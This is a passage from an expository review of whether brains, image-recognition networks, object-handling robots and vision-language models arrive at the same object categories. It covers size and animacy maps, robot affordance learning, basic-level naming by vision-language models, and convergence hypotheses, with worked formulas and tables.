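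A network that favours shape on one test may still do poorly on another. Lu and colleagues showed networks scenes whose elements were arranged into the outline of an object. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs had a high shape bias on the cue-conflict images but identified only 14% of the hidden shapes. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 9%, and their most shape-biased network identified 36%. The vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 15% and 21%, although the researchers had told them to look for a shape.

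## Do size and animacy organise objects in brains and in networks?

A network that labels chairs correctly may rely on different features than people do, but it could still divide objects into the same broad groups as the human brain. The two most studied divisions are by size and by whether the object is an animal.

*Real-world size* is how big a thing is. *Retinal size* is how much of an observer's view it fills, and depends on distance. An object of size s at distance d fills a visual angle of

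θ = 2 × arctan(s / 2d)

A 4.5-metre car seen from nine metres away spans about 28 degrees of the visual field, and a one-centimetre raisin at arm's length spans about 1 degree. The raisin would have to be about two centimetres from the eye to span as much as the car. Animacy is harder to define. Some researchers compare animals with man-made objects, and others ask people to rate how animate each thing is.

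### Zones for animals, large objects and small objects

Konkle and Oliva (2012), in *A Real-World Size Organization of Object Responses in Occipitotemporal Cortex*, scanned 12 people as they looked at pictures of 200 large objects, such as cars and pianos, and 200 small ones, such as strawberries and safety pins, all shown at the same size on the screen. On the underside of the brain, areas near the midline responded more to large objects and areas further out responded more to small ones. In eight other people, the regions with the clearest preferences responded 1.5 to 1.7 times as strongly to objects of the preferred size. Most of this cortex responded to both kinds of object, but to different degrees.

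Changing the size of the pictures on the screen did not remove these preferences. In a third experiment, eight people closed their eyes and imagined objects, including a giant peach the size of a car and a tiny piano the size of a matchbox. Regions in the left hemisphere that preferred small objects still responded more to the giant peach than to the tiny piano. Konkle and Oliva concluded that the regions respond to something other than how big a person thinks the object is, such as its category or shape.

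Konkle and Caramazza (2013), in *Tripartite Organization of the Ventral Stream by Animacy and Object Size*, added animals. They showed 15 people 240 pictures, split equally among large animals, small animals, large objects and small objects. Size made a clear difference only for objects. The response patterns for small and large animals had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for small and large objects. The preferences formed a symmetrical series of zones from the underside of the brain round to its outer surface: large objects, animals, small objects, animals, large objects. Regions known to respond to faces lay almost entirely in the animal zones, and those known to respond to places lay in the large-object zones.

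The experimenters chose small objects that a person could hold and large objects that could support a person, so the result cannot show that the brain itself divides large from small at the scale of the human body.

### Handling things and finding one's way

One explanation is that people do different things with the three groups. They pick up and use small objects, sit on large ones or navigate by them, and try to work out what animals will do. On this *action-based account*, each zone develops where it does because of its long-range connections, for example to areas that control reaching or are used in navigation. Size matters less for animals because a small one can be as dangerous as a large one, and people have to work out the intentions of both. The account fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that people's judgements of what they can do with an object change at around the size of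 the human body.

The connections could be inborn, so people may not need to learn the map by handling things. This would also explain why people born without hands can have a typical overlap between brain responses to hands and tools. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports that the brain responses of two-month-olds already distinguished animate from inanimate things. The correlation with this division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults, after allowing for simpler visual features. For size, the correlations were 0.09, 0.30 and 0.26. Two-month-olds cannot use tools or walk to landmarks, so practice at either cannot have started the pattern, though it could have strengthened it later. The pattern could be inborn, or it could have started during two months of looking.

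### Pictures that nobody can recognise

The rival *form-based account* is that the three groups look different. Konkle and Oliva suggested that small objects tend to be rounder and large ones boxier, partly because of gravity. If every dimension of an object doubles, its weight increases eightfold but the area supporting it only fourfold, so each square centimetre carries twice the load. Large things therefore need different shapes or stronger materials, regardless of who is looking at them.

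Long, Yu and Konkle (2018), in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*, tested the account with *texforms*, pictures distorted to keep an object's coarse form and local texture but remove its clear outline. People cannot tell what the object was, but texforms still evoked the large-scale patterns for animacy and size. Measures of curvature and the middle layers of an image-recognition network predicted the responses well. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* that people can also sort texforms into animals and objects, or large and small things, even when they cannot identify them.

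Shape does not seem to fully explain how the brain organises objects by animacy. In *Disentangling Representations of Object Shape and Object Category in Human Visual Cortex*, Proklova, Kaiser and Peelen closely matched animate and inanimate objects in shape and still found regions that responded more strongly to one or the other. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) separated how much an animal looks like a typical animal from how much people regard it as an agent with intentions. Each factor explained a separate part of the brain's response to animals, and together they explained all of the variation from less to more animate.

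The two accounts also overlap. Konkle and Oliva proposed that size-related shapes, typical viewing distances and actions all favour the same layout of the map. Large things usually extend further towards the edges of a person's view, and early visual areas already represent the centre and edges separately. But viewing distance depends on the body. If an observer examined raisins from five centimetres away, they would span about 11 degrees of its view rather than 1, and its experience of large and small things might differ less.

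### Fifteen properties in three brains

Most of these studies used a few hundred pictures of isolated objects. Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart (2026), in *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex*, analysed scans of three people who had each seen 8,640 natural photographs of 720 kinds of thing. The animacy map reappeared in all three. The size map was more complicated, with an extra zone for small things and a preference for larger things in a region that responds to faces. Large and small animals also evoked different responses, contrary to the three-part division, and one supposed small-object region responded most strongly to small animals. The researchers still found these differences when they analysed only the categories from the original experiments, and could not explain them.

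They then compared animacy and size with 13 other properties, such as heaviness, curvature and whether a thing can move by itself. All 15 produced smooth maps, partly because many of the properties tend to occur together. To separate them, the researchers added each property to all 16,384 combinations of the other 14 and averaged the improvements in prediction. Suppose there were only two properties, and animacy alone explained 20% of the variation in a region, the ability to move 24%, and both together 26%. Animacy adds 20 points alone and 2 when added to the ability to move, so its share is the average, 11%. The ability to move adds 24 points alone and 6 when added to animacy, so its share is 15%.

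In the real data, an object's ability to move explained considerably more than animacy did in two regions known for responding to faces and bodies. In regions that respond to places, whether people can move the object explained slightly more than its size did. No property was best in every region. With three participants, the study gives little evidence about how much people vary, but it weakens the claim that size and animacy are the basic axes of the map. They may be convenient names for a mixture of properties that occur together.

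### Axes in networks that have never handled anything

Image-recognition networks can be used to test the form-based account because they learn from pictures without acting on anything. A late layer of such a network turns each picture into a list of thousands of numbers. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction in which these lists vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on.

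Bao and colleagues (2020) used this method on AlexNet, an early recognition network, and proposed that part of a monkey's visual cortex is a coarse map of the resulting *object space*, as Doshi and Konkle (2023) recount in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*. One of the space's two main axes separates animate from inanimate things, and the other runs from compact, "stubby" shapes to "spiky" ones with parts that stick out. The space also predicted what neurons in uncharted regions would respond to. Monkeys have hands, so this does not show that a different body leads to the same map. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* offers a more distant comparison, reporting that tree shrews' visual neurons also favour different sectors of this space, including the sector for faces.

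Huang, Song and Liu (2022), in *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space*, found that AlexNet's second component tracked real-world size. It followed the logarithm of size, so the step from a 10-centimetre cup to a one-metre table is as large as the step from the table to a 10-metre bus. To find out where this axis came from, they varied what the network was trained on and which pictures they tested it with. In the results table, the match with true size is a correlation, with a maximum of 1, and the fit is the share of variation along the axis that the logarithm of size explains.

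| Training | Test pictures | Match with true size | Fit of the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Ordinary objects | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Single objects without backgrounds | Ordinary objects | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Only two labels, living thing or artefact | Ordinary objects | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| Photographs repainted in other styles | Ordinary objects | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary photographs | Silhouettes | 0.89 | 0.34 |
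| Ordinary photographs | Textures only | 0.73 | 0.33 |

An untrained network had no size axis, and the trained network could not extract size from pictures with both shape and texture scrambled. So the network needed training on pictures to develop the axis, but not backgrounds or detailed labels. When Huang and colleagues scanned people, silhouettes evoked the size pattern and textures did not, which resembles the difference in shape bias between people and older networks.

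*Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, from December 2025, supports this. It separated real-world size from retinal size and distance in natural photographs. Compared with distance, real-world size appeared later in electrical recordings from people's brains and in deeper layers of the networks.

### A map that sorts itself

An axis in a network does not explain why neighbouring parts of the brain prefer similar things. Doshi and Konkle added a *self-organising map* to a trained AlexNet to see whether the layout would follow. The map is a grid of 20 by 20 units, each with its own preferred list of feature values. For every picture, the unit whose list matches best moves closer to the picture, and its neighbours on the grid move a little too:

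new value = old value + r × h × (picture's value − old value)

Here r is the speed of learning, and h is 1 for the best-matching unit and smaller for units further away. For example, if r is 0.1 and a picture has a value of 10 on some feature, a best-matching unit that starts at 2 moves to 2.8, and a neighbour that starts at 2 with h = 0.5 moves to 2.4. After many pictures, nearby units respond most strongly to similar things.

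When Doshi and Konkle tested the finished map with the pictures from Konkle and Caramazza's experiment, they found large zones for animals and for objects, and for big and for small things. Texforms produced almost the same zones as the original pictures, with correlations of 0.93 for animacy and 0.85 for size. Clusters for faces and for scenes also emerged. Maps built on an untrained network or on raw pixels had no such zones, so the zones came from what the network had learned. The map lacked some known features of the brain's layout, and Doshi and Konkle do not claim that the brain develops by this procedure.

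Other researchers build the pressure to keep similar units together into the training. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) does this with unlabelled videos to model a brain area that responds to motion, and notes that earlier networks of this kind had reproduced patches for particular categories from still images. It shows that such maps can form without human labels, but it does not test size or animacy.

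### Photographs taken at human distances

These networks learned to represent size and animacy from pictures, without having bodies or acting. This is good evidence against the claim that learning these dimensions requires bodily experience. It is weaker evidence that any observer would learn them, because people took the photographs.

The photographers chose the distance and angle, as with the photographs of chairs that pigeons sorted. People tend to show a cup from slightly above and a building from the ground, which affects the shapes in the images a network receives. Huang and colleagues ruled out backgrounds and the size of the object in the picture as necessary clues, but not the angle. People also designed the shapes of many of the objects to fit human bodies.

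Researchers could test how much the human point of view matters by training the same network on footage from cameras carried by much smaller or larger observers. If the animacy axis stayed the same and the size axis changed, size would depend more on the human point of view than animacy does. The measure of size would also need care, because it can build in human categories. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), for example, assigns each picture a size by looking up its broad category, such as insect or vehicle, in a table of perceived sizes.

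### Above the basic level

These divisions, like the boundary that Feng and colleagues found near body size, are too broad to explain the basic level. "Large inanimate object" also cuts across superordinate categories, since it includes sofas and cars but not the small members of *vehicle* or *clothing*.

Removing the size axis from Huang and colleagues' network lowered its accuracy on a thousand labels from 52.6% to 48.5%, so the network mostly used other information to tell the labels apart. Being large or animate is a feature of broad groups, so adding such features to a list raises the category utility of broader categories relative to *chair* and *dog*.

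People show the same separation with texforms, which they can sort by animacy and size but cannot name at the basic level. This may help explain why people in the experiments by Macé and colleagues detected an animal faster than a bird. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, Henderson, Park and colleagues (2025) similarly hypothesise that simple visual features are enough to tell animals from vehicles, but telling kinds of bird apart may need complex ones.

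The broad divisions need not come first in development, however. The infant study found that the brains of two-month-olds distinguished basic-level categories as well as animate from inanimate things. Infants that young don't yet know names for objects, so the result does not explain why people later settle on the word "chair".

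## Do robots that learn by handling objects arrive at human categories?

Image-recognition networks learn from photographs that people took. A robot can instead collect its own evidence, with a hand that need not resemble a human one. It performs an action on an object, records what happens, and learns which actions have which effects on which objects. Roboticists call the result a model of affordances, but they use the word more loosely than Gibson did, usually dropping his idea that animals perceive affordances directly, without internal representations (Yaseen, Thill and Raja, 2026, *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*).

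For example, suppose a robot has pushed many balls and boxes, and the balls rolled 90% of the time and the boxes 10%. Boxes are three times as common as balls. The robot now pushes something unfamiliar, and it rolls. The probability that it is a ball is

P(ball | rolled) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75

From the same record, the robot can predict what a push will do to a ball, or choose to push when the goal is to make something roll. But people first had to tell it which objects were balls. This is *supervised* learning, in which the robot learns to apply labels supplied by people to new objects. In *unsupervised* learning, the robot forms its own groups, so only this method can show which categories a robot would arrive at by itself.

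### A hundred objects and twenty labels

*Grounding semantic categories in behavioral interactions* (Sinapov, Schenck and colleagues, 2014) reports one of the largest supervised experiments. The robot had two arms, three-fingered hands, a microphone and a camera. It handled 100 household objects, which the researchers had sorted into 20 categories of five, including balls, cups and wicker baskets. The fullest account is Sinapov's 2013 dissertation, *Behavior-grounded multi-sensory object perception and exploration by a humanoid robot*.

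The robot looked at each object and then grasped, lifted, held, shook, dropped, tapped, poked, pushed and pressed it. It did all this five times per object, for 5,000 actions in total, while recording sounds, the forces in its arm joints, visual details and movement in the camera image. The researchers trained a learning program on four objects from each category and then tested whether it could label the fifth, which was new to it. They rotated the objects so that each was the new one once.

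With all the behaviours and senses combined, the program labelled 97% of the trials correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. A simpler program reached 94.6%. The table shows the better program's accuracy after a single behaviour. In the last column, the program also used colour for looking and movement in the image for the other behaviours.

| Behaviour | Sound | Joint forces | Visual details | All senses |
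|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 72.8% | 69.6% | 76.8% | 88.8% |
| Poke | 65.9% | 63.9% | 74.7% | 85.4% |
| Tap | 63.3% | 50.7% | 77.3% | 82.4% |
| Lift | 48.1% | 63.7% | 65.9% | 79.0% |
| Press | 62.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 77.4% |
| Shake | 49.3% | 57.7% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Drop | 47.9% | 34.9% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Look | – | – | 58.8% | 67.7% |
| Hold | 30.2% | 43.9% | 58.1% | 67.0% |
| Grasp | 45.7% | 38.7% | 57.1% | 65.2% |

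Pushing, poking and tapping were the most informative behaviours, and a robot could do all three with a stick. Grasping, which depends most on the hand, was the least informative. From the final positions of its three fingers, the robot identified the category only 21.5% of the time. So its success at recovering human categories probably depended little on having a hand with fingers.

Some of what the robot sensed depended on its body. Lifting and holding make little noise, but recognition from sound was still better than chance for both. Sinapov suggests that the microphone may have picked up the robot's own motors, which sound different when the load is heavier. People don't have this cue to an object's weight.

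Different categories needed different behaviours and senses. The best cue for wooden blocks was the sound they made when tapped. For egg-colouring cups, which vary in colour but have the same shape and material, the best cue was the force felt when pressing them. For a category of blue containers of different weights, it was colour. For each category, the five most useful combinations of behaviour and sense worked nearly as well as all 39.

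The robot also saved time by choosing each behaviour based on what it had learned so far. If it had narrowed an object down to an egg or a ball, for instance, it chose the behaviour least likely to make it confuse the two. With this strategy, the simpler program came close to its best accuracy after four behaviours, compared with eight when it chose at random.

### Labels at several levels

Not all of the 20 categories were at the basic level. *Ball*, *cup* and *basket* are, but the researchers also separated large stuffed animals from small ones, and cans of food from cans of drink. Some other categories were sets assembled for the experiment, such as containers with different contents. *Metal object* groups things by material, whatever kind of thing they are.

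*Metal object* was also the hardest category. Its five objects were a tea jar, a covered cup, a food can, a thermos and a cylinder with flowers on it. A different metal cup counted as a cup, and other food cans had their own category. The robot mostly confused metal objects with tin boxes. In a separate test, the researchers left some categories out of training to see whether the robot would notice that an object was new. When they left out drink cans, the robot labelled them metal objects, which counted as an error even though the cans were metal. It did better with an Easter egg, which it first labelled a ball. It then rejected that label because the egg was less similar to the known balls than they were to each other.

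As with the pigeons, success with new examples suggests that the members of each category shared something the robot could sense. But the researchers had chosen the five objects in each category to be alike in some respects. All five plastic pipes had the same shape, colour and material, for example, so the researchers had partly created the clusters themselves. The robot also never had to choose between "can" and "drink can" for one object, so its accuracy does not show which level it would favour.

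Sinapov built a taxonomy from the program's mistakes, placing two categories close together if the program often confused them. He did not expect it to match how a person would organise the objects. The taxonomy started from the 20 human labels, so it shows which human categories are similar for this robot, but not which categories the robot would form on its own.

### Groups that nobody labelled

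*DeepSym* (2020) describes a robot that formed its own categories. A neural network compressed an image of an object into a few units that could only be on or off, then used them to predict the effects of the robot's actions on the object. An automatic search selected two units, which allow four combinations, so the robot had four categories. The researchers interpreted them as "pushable", "rollable in single direction", "pushable and insertable" and "rollable in all directions".

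None of these is a basic-level category. Cubes and upright cylinders fell into the same group because they behaved alike under every action the robot could perform on a single object. By the same logic, a can lying on its side should belong to a group that rolls, but a person would still call it a can. "Rollable in all directions" comes closest to a human category, and it might pick out exactly the balls if the table held no oranges or marbles.

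The number and content of these groups depend on the robot's actions. If the robot could also tip things over, a cube and an upright cylinder would no longer behave alike, and it would have a reason to separate them. Limiting the number of units penalises extra categories, much as averaging does in category utility. With enough units and a wide enough range of actions, the robot could tell almost any two objects apart.

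For comparison, *DeepSym* trained a network with the same kind of on/off units to reproduce the images. Its categories were of little use for predicting the effects of actions. Things that look alike may behave differently, so a robot that must predict behaviour has a reason to form groups that a system trained only to reproduce images would not.

In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction*, Kilic, Kartal and colleagues (2026) had a robot form categories of actions as well as objects. In *DeepSym* and similar earlier systems, researchers had defined the actions. This robot explored at random and recorded the whole course of each interaction, including the object's path, the force on the robot's wrist and contact inside the gripper. An agent that recorded only the outcome could not tell pushing an object to a spot from picking it up and putting it down there.

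To categorise an unfamiliar object, the robot acts on it a few times and compares the effects with those it predicts for each category. Suppose, for simplicity, that a certain push moves objects in category A 10 cm and objects in category B 30 cm, and that it moves the new object 27 cm. The squared errors are (27 − 10)² = 289 for A and (27 − 30)² = 9 for B, so the robot puts the object in B, whatever it looks like. In moving and stacking tasks, Kilic and colleagues found that plans based on this method were more precise than plans based on the object's appearance, for both familiar and new objects.

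This is good evidence that categories based on effects are useful to a robot, but relying on effects may also make them differ more from human categories. A full milk carton and an empty one look the same, and people call both cartons, but they respond differently to a push. This method could therefore separate them, and might group the full carton with a brick.

In *A Behavior–Grounded Approach to Forming Object Categories* (Griffith, Sinapov and colleagues, 2011), a robot performed six behaviours on 20 objects. It formed 12 groupings, one for each combination of behaviour and sense, and then combined them into one. The aim was to separate containers from non-containers, a division by use that is broader than *cup* or *basket*. The researchers did not label the objects, but they chose a collection that included both kinds.

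The robot in *Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot* (2024) divided the space in front of it into regions and treated each region as a category. After the researchers changed how it split regions, the borders followed the edges of objects much more closely. But a program given an example from one unlabelled category chose a different category, whose images were almost identical to the example. The robot seems to have had several categories for things that looked the same, the opposite error from grouping cubes with cylinders.

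Across these projects, the robots' own groups were sometimes broader than the basic level and sometimes narrower, which shows that learning from one's own actions does not automatically lead to human categories. Robots might still be able to form those categories without labels, since the researchers were not trying to reproduce them.

### Changing the gripper

A suction cup can lift a sealed box by its smooth top but not a wicker basket, because air leaks through the weave. A two-fingered gripper could pick up the basket by its rim but not a box wider than its jaws can open. A five-fingered hand could probably lift both. If each robot sorted objects by whether it could lift them, the three would group boxes and baskets differently.

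In *Cross-Embodied Affordance Transfer through Learning Affordance Equivalences* (2024), two simulated robots tried to grasp and lift ten objects. The robot with a three-fingered hand could lift all ten, but the one with a narrow gripper could lift only five because the rest were too big. The category "graspable" therefore differed between the robots, and a boundary based on size can split a basic-level category by putting a large ball and a small one in different groups. The system could still represent both robots' experience together, and it made correct predictions for objects of sizes not in its training set.

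Uğur's doctoral thesis, *Sağlarlık Öğrenimi İçin Gelişimsel Bir Çerçeve*, similarly reports that the affordances learned by mobile robots and robot arms were relative to the robot. A change of tool may also affect what a robot learns. In *Cross-Tool and Cross-Behavior Perceptual Knowledge Transfer for Grounded Object Recognition* (2023), one robot with a two-fingered gripper explored 15 materials, such as salt, water and kidney beans, with six tools, including a whisk and a plastic spoon. The researchers chose the tools because each captures different properties of the materials.

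Yaseen and colleagues studied which parts of an object a gripper can use. They took 105 tools on which people had marked the regions suited to different uses, and kept the regions for grasping and for wrapping the hand around. A simulated arm then tried to grip these regions with one of two grippers, whose jaws open to 85 and 140 millimetres. Only the wider gripper could close around the body of a mug 95 millimetres wide, but either could grip a thin handle.

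The researchers placed each object in 200 positions and had the arm approach each marked point in five ways. A point counted as usable if at least one attempt lifted the object stably. This standard is lenient, because if every attempt had a 20% chance of success, the point would count as usable with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

They then trained a network to predict the usable regions from an object's shape and a list of 21 numbers describing the robot. Four numbers gave its reach, five the dimensions of its gripper and 12 the limits of its joints. Changing the list gives predictions for another robot. The network did better than a version without the list, so shape alone was not enough to predict where a given robot could grasp.

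This matters for the idea that parts connect an object's appearance to its use. People group mugs partly by a handle that fits their fingers, but for a robot with wide jaws the handle may be just a piece that sticks out. The robot could still use the handle to recognise mugs, but it would have less reason to distinguish them from tumblers.

### Learning from people's hands

Most systems that predict affordances from images learn from people's judgments of what they could do with an object, such as the marks on the 105 tools. Others learn from video. Bahl and colleagues, cited by Yaseen and colleagues, extracted affordances from videos of people and used them to guide robots. Kilic and colleagues describe recent systems that use *foundation models*, large networks trained on general collections of images or text, to work out how to handle a new object from a single example.

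When such a robot reaches for a mug's handle, it agrees with people partly because it learned from them. The people who marked the images or appeared in the videos chose the handle because it suited their hands.

Testing the predictions on a real or simulated robot removes only some of this influence. In the method of Yaseen and colleagues, the robot tries only the points that people marked, and everything else counts as background. Suppose people mark 100 points on an object, and the robot can succeed at 40 of them and at 30 others that nobody marked. The training data would contain the 40 and miss the 30. The robot can therefore learn that it lacks some human affordances, but not that it has some that people lack. For example, a suction cup might work best on the flat middle of a lid, which people might never mark as a place to grasp.

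A better test would cluster a robot's own data without using labels. Sinapov and colleagues have published their robot's recordings, so researchers could group the 100 objects by sound, force and appearance and check whether *ball*, *cup* and *basket* emerge before broader and narrower groups. They would then need to repeat the experiment with a suction cup and a two-fingered gripper. If the same groups emerged each time, the hand could not have produced them. The collection should also include stones, fruit and branches, because human hands have already shaped cups and baskets.

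## Would an AI system without a human body favour the same level?

Researchers have begun to test this on vision-language models, which have no bodies. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) showed two models 50 photographs from each of 565 categories and asked them to describe the main subject "in minimal words". An answer counted as basic-level if it contained the category's label. Llama 3.2 Vision used the label for 60% of the photographs and Molmo for 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts on the subject, this fell to 54% and 49%. Sawyer and colleagues concluded that the models favour the basic level as people do, and use it less when they act as experts.

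The design supports a weaker conclusion. Sawyer and colleagues treated any share above 50% as a sign of a human-like preference, because the basic level is the one people use most. But when there are three levels, one can be the most used with a share of 34%. And 60% looks low compared with people, since 99% of the names that students wrote in 1976 were at the basic level.

The true share could be higher or lower than the reported 60% because answers were scored by word matching. Every answer without the label counted as a superordinate or subordinate name, so a model that said "couch" for a picture labelled "sofa" would have been marked as missing the basic level. One picture labelled "banana" seems to show a child in front of a banana tree, and a model that described the child would have been marked the same way. But "kitchen chair" would count as basic because it contains "chair".

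People had also chosen the labels, since the makers of the photograph collection, Ecoset, picked words that people use often and rate as concrete. A match therefore shows that a model uses common concrete words. Nobody gave the models a choice between "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair".

The expert result is weaker still. Each model had to name the relevant kind of expert, claim to be one and then describe the picture within 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so some answers may have been cut off before they named the object. The drop is too large to be chance, although the counts for Llama imply a test statistic of about 14, not the reported 77. But a prompt adds no knowledge, whereas Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers had spent at least ten years acquiring theirs.

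In newer tests, models name pictures freely and are graded on how specific their answers are. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) found that recent models' answers were mostly correct but tended to be broader than the human label. On pictures with very narrow labels, almost 75% of the answers were generic.

A model might say "bird" because it cannot tell which bird it is, whereas the students in 1976 wrote "chair" even though they knew most of the narrower names. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of every model, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell as the categories became narrower. To check for missing knowledge, *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* took the best of 64 answers to each picture. A good portion were still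 too broad, so the models probably lacked some of the narrower names. The paper also suggests that the models may tend to answer broadly because general words are much more common than specific ones in their training data.

### Labels, words and clusters

If a model favours the basic level because of its training data, it inherited that preference from humans, and its lack of a body tells us little. An older experiment shows how directly labels can set the level. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) compared image networks trained on subordinate labels, such as dog breeds, with networks trained on basic-level labels. The subordinate network formed several separate clusters of dogs, while the basic-level network put all the breeds into one tight cluster. Networks trained on both sets of labels did much the same as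 the basic-level network.

Names also affect what vision-language models represent. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that shapes became easier to identify from models' internal activity after the models learned names for them. The names were random strings, human names such as "Mary" or ordinary words such as "cup". If models represent named things better, they will tend to represent best the things human vocabulary covers best.

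Networks that learn without labels avoid this, although people still took the photographs they learn from. Many of these networks use *contrastive* training, in which the network learns to produce similar internal descriptions for two altered copies of one photograph and different descriptions for different photographs. Researchers then cluster the descriptions and compare the clusters with human categories.

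The clusters have matched human categories at more than one level:

- Broad categories: *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) found that contrastive networks recovered coarse human categories nearly as well as networks that had further training with labels. The label-free network in *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) even formed a clear cluster of reptiles, which a network trained with labels did not.
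- Middle categories: according to *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022), broader labels predicted an early network's clusters about as well as labels that included dog breeds, so the clusters probably did not separate breeds. *Seed the Views* (2020) similarly found that networks trained with labels had their advantage in narrow classes, such as kinds of dog.
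- Parts: *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) divided pictures into 97 clusters. One large model put the faces of several animal species into one cluster, and did the same with necks and legs.

These results do not show that label-free networks favour the middle level, because the experimenters usually choose the number of clusters, which largely determines the level. In the study of parts, for example, they added 70 clusters to see finer divisions. *Discovering Semantic Granularity in Images through Clustering of Pretrained Visual Representations* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had recognised that grouping without labels is ambiguous, because meaningful groups exist at several levels. A fair test would compare all three levels on the same pictures and use a penalty for extra categories to determine the number of clusters.

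An AI system's training data can reflect a human body even if the system has none. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) describes networks trained without labels on video from cameras that young children wore. Each child's height, reach and interests helped determine what the camera recorded. The networks' representations supported accurate categorisation but did not strictly correspond to abstract categories.

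### Why different learners might agree

The argument that an AI system would favour the same level applies the world-structure explanation to all learners. If features cluster in the world, and any learner with limited memory or time benefits from representing the clusters instead of every feature, learners with different bodies should find the same clusters. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls a general version of this claim the *natural abstraction hypothesis*.

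*Natural Latents* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. A *latent variable* is something unobserved that accounts for what an observer does see. Suppose x is what someone sees of a chair's back and y what they see of its legs. A latent variable L is *natural* if it meets two conditions. Once L is known, the back says nothing more about the legs:

P(x, y | L) = P(x | L) × P(y | L)

An observer can work out L from the back alone or from the legs alone. A system that has to predict legs from backs through a narrow channel should pass on only L, the least information it needs for the prediction. A system that must cope when part of the object is hidden should also track L, since every part reveals it. Two such systems would arrive at the same variable whatever their bodies. The paper presents this as an intuitive expectation, and only for cases where natural latents exist.

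However, the theory does not clearly pick out the basic level. Suppose half of all chairs are entirely wooden and half entirely metal. Knowing only that something is a chair, an observer would give its legs a 50% chance of being wooden. After seeing a wooden back, the observer would be certain that the legs are wooden. So *chair* fails the first condition and *wooden chair* meets it. A learner could ignore the remaining uncertainty and stop at *chair*, but how much it can ignore depends on the learner.

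Huh and colleagues made a similar prediction about neural networks in 2024, which they called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They proposed that as networks grow and improve, they come to represent things in increasingly similar ways, even when some are trained on images and others on text, because they approach one statistical model of reality.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures exaggerate this trend. Networks that use longer lists of numbers look more alike even when they have nothing in common, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which makes a good match by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the data so that the pictures shown to one network no longer matched the captions given to the other, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After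 the correction, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared.

Networks still agreed on which items were near neighbours, though not on how far apart those neighbours were. If two unrelated networks each listed the 10 items closest to a given item in a set of 1,000, their lists would share about 1% of their entries (10/999) on average. Actual networks shared more than this, and larger networks agreed more.

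Researchers still dispute whether AI models are converging. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the loss of overall similarity may come from how the correction handles the best match among many layers, which would leave the question open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random settings were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure called CKA. It concludes that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared designs and data. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so part of the 0.864 may be an artefact. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

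Agreement about which objects are similar would not show that two systems favour the same basic level. The nearest neighbours of a kitchen chair are probably other kitchen chairs, then other chairs, then stools and tables. Two systems could agree on this order while one uses "kitchen chair" as its basic category and the other uses "chair". The networks in these comparisons also mostly learned from pictures and text that people made. Systems that predict the effects of their own actions would be a better test for differently built agents, but according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers had hardly explored whether the hypothesis extends to them.

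### What a category costs

The case against agreement is that the best level depends on which features an agent detects, what categories cost it and what it wants to do. Category utility already showed how the level can move when the feature list changes. A formula in Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, shows how it can move when only the costs change:

score = complexity + β × distortion

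*Complexity* is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is, and it grows as categories become narrower. *Distortion* is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category. The weight β sets how much distortion matters relative to complexity. Lower scores are better.

The example again has eight objects in two broad groups of four, each made up of two pairs. Putting everything in one group takes 0 bits, the broad level 1 bit, the pairs 2 bits and single objects 3 bits. The assumed distortions at these four levels are 5.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.

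| β | One group | Broad level | Middle level | Single objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.2 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | **2.5** | 3.0 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 | **3.0** |

The objects and their features stay the same throughout, but the best level shifts from broad categories to middle ones to single objects as precision becomes more important or storage takes fewer resources. Narrow categories are therefore favoured when storage and search take few resources, as Rosch's principle of cognitive economy implies.

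### What language models have picked up from words

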